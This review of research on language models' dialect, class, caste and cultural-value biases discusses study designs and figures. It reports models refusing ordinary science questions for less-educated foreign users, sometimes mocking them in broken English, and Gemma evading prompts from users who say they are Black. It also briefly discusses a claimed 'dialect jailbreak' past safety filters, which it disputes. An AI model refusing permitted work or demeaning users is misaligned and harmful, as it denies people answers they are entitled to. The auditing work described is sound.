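Even when the models saw one tweet at a time, they gave the standard versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The largest effects concerned language. Effect sizes were between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation but below 0.2 for determination. For Llama, nine of the twelve traits had effects below 0.5. The prompts asked about the tweet, not its author, so a low score for articulation is partly a judgement that AAE is bad English. This judgement reflects standard-language ideology,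 but it is a milder finding than a belief that the author is stupid.

Showing both versions together made the gaps larger for most traits, as in the DeepSeek-V3 results above. Employers may ask a model to rank applicants against one another, so an audit of a ranking tool should also include side-by-side ratings. The researchers also report the average absolute difference between paired scores, but random variation makes that figure positive even in an unbiased model, so the effect sizes are the better evidence.

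They then tried to train the bias out of Llama with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. For each pair, they used the model's own rating of the standard tweet as the target for both versions, so that training would bring the two ratings closer together. When the model rated the tweets separately, the effect size shrank for about half of the traits, including laziness, incoherence and unsophistication, but grew for others, such as aggression and rudeness. When it rated them side by side, the effect size shrank for only four of the twelve traits. The paper also contradicts itself on intelligence and articulation, listing them as successes in one place and as failures in another.

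Instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, including in side-by-side comparisons, but the results varied more between runs. Neither method is ready for a hiring tool. The fine-tuning result shows why an auditor should repeat the whole test, in both formats and for every trait, after any fix.

### How speakers of ten varieties rated the replies

Most dialect speakers will write to a chatbot and read its reply, whereas chatbots are rarely asked to judge a stranger's tweet. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied such exchanges in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, using messages in standard American and British English and eight other varieties: AAE and Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. Native speakers wrote the messages, which covered everyday subjects such as family news and travel tips.

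First, the researchers counted ten typical features of each variety in about 50 messages and in GPT-3.5's replies. The replies kept 78% of the features of American English, 72% for British, 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan, and 2% to 4% for the rest. They tended to keep more features of varieties with more potential speakers, which would fit a link with the amount of training text. Nearly any standard prose contains the features counted for American English, so the high American figure doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 was imitating its American users. Replies to British users also used less British spelling, with the share of distinctively British replies falling by 40 percentage points.

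Next, native speakers of each variety rated replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight were on average

- 25% more demeaning
- 19% more stereotyping
- 15% more condescending
- 9% worse at understanding the message
- 8% less natural.

They were also rated 10% more respectful. The researchers suggest this may be because some people find standard English respectful in itself. Replies to Indian and Jamaican English seemed the most demeaning. AAE speakers were the exception on stereotyping, as their ratings were no worse than those from speakers of the standard varieties. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had worked on AAE in particular, but have no evidence.

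These percentages come from different people reading different messages. The Indian and Nigerian messages were letters from a research corpus, the Singaporean ones were texts, and the American ones came from Reddit. A gap could therefore come from the genre or from one group rating more strictly. At least 11 people rated each variety, but most lived in Europe or North America because of where the recruitment platform operates. The study is strong evidence that many speakers disliked the replies, but weaker evidence that dialect alone was the cause.

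Asking the model to match the user's style did not solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 imitated the user's message, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were rated 18% higher for stereotyping. Stereotyping rose even more in GPT-4's imitations of standard English, which narrowed the gap between standard and other varieties. The researchers never tested GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so the GPT-4 results don't describe its ordinary replies.

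The speakers' comments were just as divided. A Nigerian participant was glad to find ChatGPT "responding like people like me", while a Singaporean found its exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". One AAE speaker was disturbed by the idea of a chatbot using the dialect. A developer can't satisfy all of them with one default. Silently correcting a user's AAE would be another problem.

### Dialect against stated identity

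*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B respond to what users say about themselves and to how they write. Each model completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English (AAE), Singlish or standard English.

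Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma gave about 2,200 answers in each condition, so the published counts translate into these rates:

| How the user wrote | Evasions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, says "Black" | 630 | 29% |
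| Standard English, says "White" or "Singaporean" (average) | 424 | 19% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías call the low evasion rates for AAE and Singlish a "dialect jailbreak" that gets past safety filters. But AAE users met slightly more evasions than people who wrote in standard English and stated no identity, so the large drop comes from leaving out the introduction. Singlish users did meet fewer evasions than standard English users. However, the study used only one sentence in each dialect, and the researchers wrote the AAE one with a language model's help, so the exact wording could explain either result.

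The effect of the word "Black" is harder to attribute to something else, because only that word changed, replacing "White" or "Singaporean" in an otherwise identical sentence. In the regression, refusals were an estimated 7.5 percentage points higher with "Black" than with "White". In most of the failures, the model asked for a fuller prompt, so a safety filter may not have caused them, but the user still didn't get an answer.

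The researchers also measured whether answers were more negative about their subjects than Wikipedia was. Answers to AAE and Singlish instructions were slightly more negative than answers to standard ones, by 0.006 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this a loss of protection. In one of their examples, though, the more negative answer was also more informative. Dialect users read that a court had convicted a politician of corruption, while users who stated an identity read that he had got into "legal trouble".

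### Which findings hold in newer models

Post-trained models from 2024 and 2025 still rate AAE tweets worse than their Standard English translations, and models as recent as GPT-5 Mini still match German dialect speakers with stereotypical roles. This supports Hofmann and colleagues' view that ordinary feedback training doesn't remove covert bias.

The contrast Hofmann and colleagues drew between overt and covert bias needs a correction. Bui and colleagues found that stating that someone writes in a dialect produced more bias than showing a text in it. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side ratings, though with separate ratings the label reduced the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Both teams say this contradicts the earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, not a dialect. Developers have trained models to avoid insulting Black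 people but have probably put much less effort into statements about "Bavarian dialect" or "AAE", so a model's answers can be polite about a named race and prejudiced about a named dialect. An auditor should test how a model responds to the name of the group, the name of the dialect and text written in the dialect.

The courtroom results and the link between AAE and low-prestige jobs come from GPT-4 and older models, and the job link had already weakened in GPT-3.5. Fleisig and colleagues' ratings are also of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of the models in these studies is newer than 2025.

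Repeating the conviction test would take only about 180 texts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, if it were still as large as GPT-4's. The death sentence test would need about 650 per dialect for the same chance. Even if a company hides word probabilities, an auditor can run these tests by having the model write out its verdicts and counting the answers.

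## Testing for class and caste bias

A matched-text test works for dialect because the same message can be written in two dialects, but there is no equivalent pair for class. Researchers usually measure socioeconomic status (SES) by income, education and occupation, which can point to different classes for the same person, as with a graduate who drives a taxi or a builder who left school at 16 and owns the firm. A person's messages may not reveal any of the three.

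The signs of class also change from country to country. Fluent English suggests an expensive education in India, but it is a very weak sign of class in Ohio. In the United States, class overlaps with race. Hofmann and colleagues found that older models linked AAE with low-prestige jobs, but the models could have been responding to either race or class.

A model can disadvantage poorer people even when it has no information about the user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models tend to leave places with disadvantaged populations out of their recommendations, so a request for a good restaurant may never return one in a poor neighbourhood. They also recall facts about lower-income countries less accurately.

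### What each signal of class brings with it

The clearest signal of class is a direct statement, such as "I work as a cleaner", in which an auditor can change one word and leave the rest alone. But a job title also suggests a gender and a level of technical knowledge, so a model that explains chemistry more simply to a cleaner than to a pharmacist may be making a sensible guess about what each of them knows. As with race, a model that does well when the prompt names the group may not do as well with users who never mention their job.

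Writing style is a more realistic signal of class than stated income, since few people tell a chatbot what they earn. But style also varies with age, region, ethnicity and occasion. It varies with subject too, as it did in the school newspapers that Gururangan and colleagues studied.

Changing a surname alters only one word and gives no information about writing ability. In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn (2025) collected 72,000 AI evaluations of 600 American and Thai surnames. Elite surnames raised the ratings for power, intelligence and wealth, and the intelligence ratings appeared to account for much of the effect on later decisions. The study included similar-sounding variants of the elite names, which helps to rule out an effect of sound alone. But a very famous surname refers to particular people, so a model may be recalling a family's history instead of inferring a stranger's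 class. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ImplicitBBQ* that the names of ordinary families carry no consistent signal of socioeconomic status.

Results from one signal of a user's background may not hold for another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared stated identities, past conversations and names. In a set of everyday moral disputes, the difference between users aged 35 to 54 and older users reversed direction when a past conversation signalled the user's age instead of the user stating it. Both differences were tiny but statistically reliable. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) varied many signals at once, using an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 user profiles, with different family backgrounds, connections and assets. These profiles resemble what a chatbot's memory might hold about someone, but this method can't show which detail a model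 responded to.

### Asking models to choose between classes

*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with prompts that named each person's class. One of its 40 question templates asked which of two people to hire for an important client-facing job, based on first impressions of their clothes. Others asked whom to blame or exclude. The researchers filled each template with every pairing of working, middle, upper-middle and upper class, which made 240 prompts, and told the models to pick one person each time.

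Two people read every answer and marked it as biased if it favored a class, repeated a stereotype or treated class as a sign of competence. Refusals and answers that challenged the question counted as unbiased.

| Models | Biased answers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2 models) | 0.4% to 1.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 5.4% to 7.1% |
| Other open models (7) | 5.4% to 20.8% |
| Mistral (2 models) | 27.9% to 33.8% |

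Biased answers were most common on lifestyle and living standards (25%) and on urban and rural backgrounds (21%). They were rare on education (2%) and criminality (0.3%).

These rates partly measure how readily a model refuses a bad question. Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the prompts and Mistral's fewer than 20%. A model that refuses to choose between "a working class person" and "an upper class person" might still accept a reasonable request to compare two real CVs, and rank them by the applicants' addresses. The rates also don't show which class a model favors. Any preference counts as bias, so a model that always chose the working-class applicant could score as badly as one that never did.

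Kumar and colleagues, who work at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, conclude that bias is greatest between the classes furthest apart, but their figures contradict this. The bias rate was 18.9% for upper against upper-middle class and only 10.6% for upper against working class. Perhaps the models treat questions about working-class people as sensitive and refuse them, but answer when asked to choose between two well-off applicants.

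### Replacing the label with a detail

Vedula and colleagues tested whether models still avoid stereotyped answers when a detail implies a person's group instead of a label naming it. They started from BBQ, whose short stories each mention two people and end with a question, such as which of them has trouble remembering things. Half of the stories don't give enough information to answer, so the correct answer is "Unknown". The researchers replaced labels such as "the old man" with "Person A" and added details such as "Person A has wrinkles". They took 140 candidate details from a database of common associations and kept the 60 for which human annotators largely agreed on the group. One of these details, being homeless, signalled poverty.

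For stories without an answer, their bias score simplifies to

bias = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

A model that gives 60 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite ones and 30 "Unknown" scores 0.50.

The average SES score of eight open models rose from 0.03 when the story named the group to 0.43 when it gave only a detail. Across all six dimensions in the benchmark, the share of correct "Unknown" answers fell from 87% to 27%. The new format didn't cause these changes, since every open model answered "Unknown" at least 93% of the time when the researchers used irrelevant details, such as a blue pen.

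The models were more accurate and less biased when the story contained the answer. When they chose a person, they chose the right one at least 93% of the time, and the average bias score was only 0.03. The details therefore rarely changed the models' answers when the evidence was clear. That is still a problem for an employer choosing among 50 similar applicants, because the evidence often does not settle the choice. But homelessness is an extreme sign of poverty, so the score of 0.43 may not apply to someone who mentions a night shift or a bus fare.

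### Continuing posts from richer and poorer forums

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that continues someone's post matches the writing style of that person's community.

To find lower-SES writers, they searched Reddit and YouTube for words about poverty, frugality and benefits, which led to forums such as r/povertyfinance and r/Frugal. For upper-SES writers, they searched for hobbies that sociologists associate with wealth, such as golf and sailing. To exclude occasional visitors on Reddit, they kept only users who had posted or commented at least ten times across the selected forums, and in at least three of them. They used one post per user, which left 1,988 lower-SES and 1,689 upper-SES posts. From YouTube, they took captions from 472 lower-SES and 622 upper-SES first-person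 videos.

Gemma 3, Mistral Small, Qwen3 and GPT-5 each received the first 25 words of a text and wrote the rest. The first prompt contained only a request to continue the text, the second added an instruction to keep the same style, and the third also included the writer's socioeconomic status. The researchers compared the continuations with the real endings on 94 measures, including word length, pronouns, sentence structure and how concrete the words were. On Reddit, 31 of these measures differed reliably between the two groups of human writers.

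The models adapted only slightly to the writers' style. Writers of lower socioeconomic status (SES) used more pronouns, verbs and adverbs, which usually makes prose less formal, and the models' continuations of their text did too. Upper-SES writers also used longer words, but the continuations didn't reflect this difference. Asking the models to keep the same style had little effect.

When told the writer's SES, all four models produced caricatures, giving lower-SES writers shorter words than they really used and upper-SES writers longer ones. Some changes went in the wrong direction. Mistral and Qwen wrote longer continuations for upper-SES posts, although real upper-SES posts were shorter.

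The claim that models imitate upper-SES style better comes mainly from a smaller test of one model, Gemma, which was given 20, 40, 60 or 80 words of a Reddit post and continued it. Extra context changed little overall, but at 80 words Gemma's style was closer to the real endings for upper-SES posts than for lower-SES ones. Results from one model and one website are too little to establish a general tendency, but they are a reason to test other models and sites.

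### Do sailing forums identify the rich?

The forum someone posts in is an imperfect guide to their class, since a sailing forum includes people who repair boats for a living and r/Frugal attracts well-paid people who enjoy saving. Bassignana and colleagues checked their sorting of posts into lower and upper socioeconomic status (SES) with seven readability formulas, because earlier research had found that people with higher incomes write more complex text. The upper-SES posts scored as more complex on six of the seven, but the differences were very small. One formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text, gave 7.04 for the lower-SES posts and 7.18 for the upper-SES ones, a gap of about a seventh of a school year.

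The forums also differ in what people use them for. Someone asking for help with an unpaid bill recounts recent events, using "I", verbs and words for time, while someone asking about a mast describes an object, using nouns and articles. Bassignana and colleagues chose grammatical measures because they consider these independent of topic, but register also affects grammar. The models may therefore have failed to adapt to a type of post, and class might have little to do with it.

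A better comparison would use posts by members of both groups in a third forum, such as one about dogs, where they write about the same things. Posts from volunteers who report their income, education and job would be better still.

Weak imitation isn't always harmful, either. The dialect speakers in Fleisig and colleagues' study disagreed about whether they wanted a chatbot to write the way they do. Weak imitation matters more when a model drafts a post in someone's name, because the post may sound like somebody else, and it matters a great deal to researchers who use models in place of poor people in surveys.

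### Worse answers for users with less schooling

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) measured whether a model gives some users fewer correct answers. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each question. All the questions were multiple choice, so the correct answer didn't depend on who was asking.

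Their main biographies mix several signals. "Jimmy" from Texas mentions his lack of schooling, writes "my talkin' ain't always proper", and likes fishing and old cars. The highly educated American is a Harvard neuroscientist who plays the violin. A difference in how a model responds to them could come from education, dialect, hobbies or fame.

The researchers therefore wrote a second set of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, but different levels of education. The table gives the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

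| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 scored about the same for everyone here, though it lost 2 to 3 points with other biographies of less educated people. Llama did much worse with any biography, and it scored lower for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself may have lowered a small model's score. Only Claude's results clearly fit the paper's title. Its score fell by 2.4 points when the American was less educated and by 25.5 points when the Iranian was, so neither education nor nationality alone explains the drop.

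Refusals count against accuracy. With the main biographies, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from the less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks for less educated Iranian or Russian users, though it answered the same questions for others.

The researchers also found condescending or mocking language "43.74% of the time" for less educated users. MIT News' *Study* (2026) specifies that this is a share of the refusals. Given the refusal rates for the American and foreign versions, this is roughly 3% of all answers to less educated users. In one example, Claude gave the correct answer, a bar graph, but in imitation broken English.

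Some of these replies suggest that Claude misunderstood whose biography it was. One began by saying it "speaks in simple, broken English" and then said that people in "my village" don't worry about investments. Another said that "my schoolin'" had focused on practical things. Claude seems to have read the biography as describing a character it should play, and a character with little schooling wouldn't know the answer. The replies are offensive either way, but if this misunderstanding caused them, the effect could disappear in a product that clearly labels the biography as information about the user.

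### Have newer models improved?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented their work at a conference in January 2026, still using the 2024 models, and no one seems to have repeated it directly on newer ones. The closest study is *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026), which varied fluency but not education or nationality. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens made 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing and gave them to 34 open models. Answers to the least fluent requests were substantially worse than answers to the most fluent.

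The models didn't copy misspellings, but they mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the request. Someone who asks for help because their English is limited may therefore get plainer and weaker English than a fluent writer would. This seems at odds with the weak adaptation that Bassignana and colleagues found, though a model could respond to a text's fluency and still miss the smaller differences between the forums in that study.

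Repeating the original study would take little compute. If the gap between the more and less educated Iranian users were still as large as it was for Claude, about 32 science questions per biography would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the gap between the two American users would take about 1,800. An auditor should also try putting the biography in a labelled user profile to test the role-playing explanation.

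### Caste as a separate ranking

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups that began in Hinduism and also exists among Indians of other religions. It has four broad orders, with Brahmins traditionally at the top, and more than 3,000 castes and subcastes. Dalits are among the groups it has long oppressed. India has banned caste discrimination, but caste still influences whom people marry and what work they do.

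For its affirmative action programmes, the Indian government recognises Scheduled Castes (about 25% of the population, including Dalits), Scheduled Tribes (9%) and Other Backward Classes (35%). Everyone else belongs to the General Castes. A Dalit who becomes rich remains a Dalit, so a test for class bias can't replace a test for caste bias. Surnames are also more useful in testing for caste bias than for class bias, because many indicate a caste.

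In *ImplicitBBQ*, caste had the highest bias of the six dimensions. The questions implied a person's caste through details such as wearing a janeu, a sacred thread that signals a Brahmin. The eight open models averaged 0.60 on caste, with a range from 0.49 to 0.71. Among the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. Those two scores are rough, because Vedula and colleagues gave the closed models only 600 questions each across all the dimensions and settings, but the gap between them and the open models is still large.

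Some models showed bias even when the caste was named. With explicit caste labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 and OpenAI's two open models scored 0.39 and 0.41, whereas explicit labels for socioeconomic status produced almost no bias on average. As with named dialects, developers have probably put less effort into reducing caste bias than racial bias.

Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered the average caste score to 0.23 and the average SES score to 0.04, though Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.56 on caste. The examples came from the same benchmark, so they may have taught the models that "Unknown" is often the right answer there.

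The comparison with gender is less secure. Vedula and colleagues call gender the least affected dimension, yet three open models scored 0.31, 0.32 and 0.38 on it. Even if the other five models had scored zero, the average would be about 0.13, which is above the 0.11 for religion.

### Whose weddings a model describes

A model can also leave a caste out. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers read every story, sorted the castes into the official categories and compared each category's share of the stories with its share of the state's population.

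Stories written from a plain request, with no memory of earlier stories, overrepresented General Castes. In birth stories, their share was 34 percentage points above their share of the population in Odisha and 54 points above it in Uttar Pradesh. In stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh, the gap was 57 points.

The researchers then gave the model its previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. In Rajasthan and Odisha, this sometimes pushed General Castes below their real share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, General Castes remained far above their real share, by as much as 43 percentage points in birth stories. Religion was even harder to change. Muslims are 14% of India's population, but most of the stories were Hindu under every type of prompt.

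There were also far more marriages between castes than in real life, which looks like progress until one considers how they could arise. If a model chose the bride's and groom's categories independently, the share of mixed couples would be

mixed couples = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

where each p is the share of one category. With invented shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, 64% of couples would be mixed. The rates in the stories were close to what this rule predicts from the states' populations, so GPT-4 Turbo may have been assigning caste labels without regard to how families arrange marriages.

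Seth and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerates the majority in its training data, a pattern they call "winner-take-all", and that more diverse data might not be enough to correct it. This is plausible, since training can amplify a small preference, but they compared the stories with the census, not with the training data. If upper-caste Hindus wrote most of the English web pages about Indian weddings, the training data could be nearly as lopsided as the stories.

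### When a model edits someone's caste

When Dhiraj Singha was applying for sociology fellowships in Bengaluru, he asked ChatGPT to improve the English in an application. ChatGPT also gave his surname as Sharma, which is associated with privileged castes, whereas Singha signals a Dalit background. It apparently derived the name from an "s" in his email address, since the application didn't mention his surname. Christopher (2025) describes the case in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, an MIT Technology Review article that covers both ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. Christopher reports that India is OpenAI's second-largest market.

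*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) reports that GPT-5 also links castes with jobs and abilities. The model often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who is clever.

The same article reports that the researcher David Sathuluri audited Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose names such as Amit Sharma, and none chose a Dalit surname. He also asked them to name a person doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand. Grok chose Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is historically tied to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude chose Kabir Verma and Ramesh Kumar.

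Sathuluri also asked the models to polish professional biographies. Gemini removed the word "Dalit" from an email by "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", and changed a "Dalit doctor" to a doctor who treats "marginalized communities". Claude kept the word in one biography and deleted it from another, while Grok was more likely to keep it. Deleting the word without being asked is a serious change for people who use it as a political identity.

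The audit gives examples without counts, and some have possible explanations other than caste bias. Sharma is a very common surname, so a model might choose it for any office worker. When Gemini wrote about a successful entrepreneur, Sunita Kamble ran a sustainable packaging company and Meena Sharma ran a venture-funded health technology firm, but their first names also differed, so the surname may not explain the difference.

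A more reliable test would run each biography 100 times, keep the first name fixed and use surnames that are equally common. It would also include biographies that say "Brahmin", to compare with those that say "Dalit". A model that deletes both words is treating caste as out of place in a professional profile, while one that deletes only "Dalit" is treating that caste as something to hide.

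## Testing which country's values a model expresses

A model could treat every dialect, class and caste alike and still present one country's opinions as common sense. To test for this, an auditor needs to know what people in different countries think, which large surveys record. In the World Values Survey, representative samples of people in dozens of countries answer the same questions about religion, family, politics and work. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs similar surveys.

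### From a survey question to a distance

The auditor asks the model a question in the survey's multiple-choice format. If the developer reveals word probabilities, the auditor records the probability of each option and rescales them to add up to one. Otherwise, the auditor can ask the same question 100 times and count how often the model picks each option.

One Pew question asks whether men make better business executives than women. Here are invented answers from two countries and a model:

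| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Country B | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 0% | 5% | 80% | 15% |

The Wasserstein distance is the least movement that would turn one row into another, counting each share of answers multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With ordered options, it equals the sum of the gaps between running totals:

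distance = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + |F₁(3) − F₂(3)|

F(k) is the share of answers in the first k options. F(1), F(2) and F(3) are 0, 0.05 and 0.85 for the model and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70 for country A, so the distance between them is 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.50. The model's distance from country B is 0.30 + 0.65 + 0.05 = 1.00. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance with four options, gives 0.17 for A and 0.33 for B. The model is closer to A than to B, and it is further from B than A is, since the distance between A and B is 0.27.

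*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure because survey options have an order. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be much closer to the country's answers than one that always answered "not at all". Kullback-Leibler divergence would be the same for both models.

The distance also depends on how spread out the answers are. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, the model's average answer is 3.1 and country A's is 2.9, a gap of only 0.2. Most of the 0.50 distance arises because the model nearly always gives the same answer, while people in country A disagree.

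### The first measurements

Santurkar and colleagues studied only the United States. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups, defined by traits such as party, age and religion. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other.

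The score is 1 minus the normalised distance, so a perfect match scores 1. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 for both liberals and very conservative people. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative. It matched liberals better, but it matched both groups less well than davinci did. This is probably partly because its answers were concentrated on a single option for some questions. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

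*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries, using 2,556 questions and one Anthropic model. It compared the model's answers with people's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also much more concentrated on one option than people's answers in any country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

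Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers closer overall to those of people in that country, but sometimes the answers reflected a stereotype. About 31% of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose this answer 0.8% of the time by default and 74% of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. It used the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, from which Saakyan and colleagues took their cultural zones. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model to answer as a person born and living in a given country. The table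 shows GPT-4o's distance from several countries on the map.

| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to those of people living there for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and up to 81% with the other GPT-4 models. But when GPT-4o answered as a Finn, its answers were as far from those of real Finns as its default answers were from those of the average country. Adding the country to a prompt would make the answers less representative for a user in Helsinki, though it would help a user in Amman a great deal.

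The map combines the average answers to ten questions into one point, so it doesn't show disagreement within a country. A model that always gave the typical Finn's answers would appear at the same point as Finland, even though many Finns would answer differently.

### Why skill in a language does not bring its speakers' values

Asking questions in a country's language, instead of naming the country, doesn't necessarily make a model's answers match the views of people there. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers were still more similar to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

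In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language express values closer to those of its speakers. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic and to write down the replies. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour on each topic with the real share.

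In the Gemma family, models with better language skills were also more closely aligned in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. In Danish and Portuguese there was no reliable link, and in Dutch the more skilled models were further from Dutch values. The highest correlation with real opinion was only about 0.4.

One reason may be that a model has learned the language from text that contains few of its speakers' opinions, as with languages it knows mainly from Bible translations. Another is that developers do most post-training in English, which could teach a model one set of attitudes that it expresses in every language.

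Danish and Dutch are useful for separating these explanations because each is spoken mainly in one country. Danish prompts should bring out Danish values if a model's values come from pretraining text, and American values if they come from post-training in English. The results don't settle which explanation is right. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local values when prompted in Dutch, three when prompted in Danish, and none when prompted in Portuguese.

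The consistency of a model's answers predicted its alignment better than its language skills did. This is partly because noise weakens any correlation. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.3 between runs, and the survey's at 0.8 between samples. Even if the model's underlying opinions matched Danish opinion perfectly, the measured correlation would be only about √(0.3 × 0.8), or 0.49. Most of the countries' opinions also correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so it takes precise measurements to tell whether a model is closer to Denmark or the United States.

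### Three models and 63 personas

In September 2026, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested whether models match the people of the countries they come from, using Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China. The test used one World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", answered from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The average survey answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was not in the survey's latest wave.

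The researchers combined country, sex, four age bands and three levels of education into 72 personas. They dropped nine that matched fewer than ten real respondents, leaving 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American personas. Each model answered 100 times as each persona. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of real people of the same description, divided by 9, the largest possible distance on a ten-point scale.

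| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its own country's population. Gemma and Bielik were both closest to the Chinese personas, while the distance between Qwen and those personas was the largest for any model and group.

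Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the good scores for China to how people's answers were distributed. In China, 52% of people answered 1, so a model that also concentrates its answers can come close. A model that always answered 1 would be only (2.8 − 1)/9, or 0.20, from the Chinese population as a whole, about the same as Gemma's score. In the United States, 39% answered 10 and many others answered 1. Given those figures and the average of 6.7, a model that always gave the same answer would be at least 0.24 from the US population. A low score for China is therefore weak evidence that a model understands Chinese opinion.

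According to the paper, Gemma answered 7 for nearly all personas in every country, but this doesn't match the paper's table. A model that always answered 7 would be at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or 0.47, from the Chinese population, more than twice Gemma's score in the table. Gemma must have given much lower answers for the Chinese personas.

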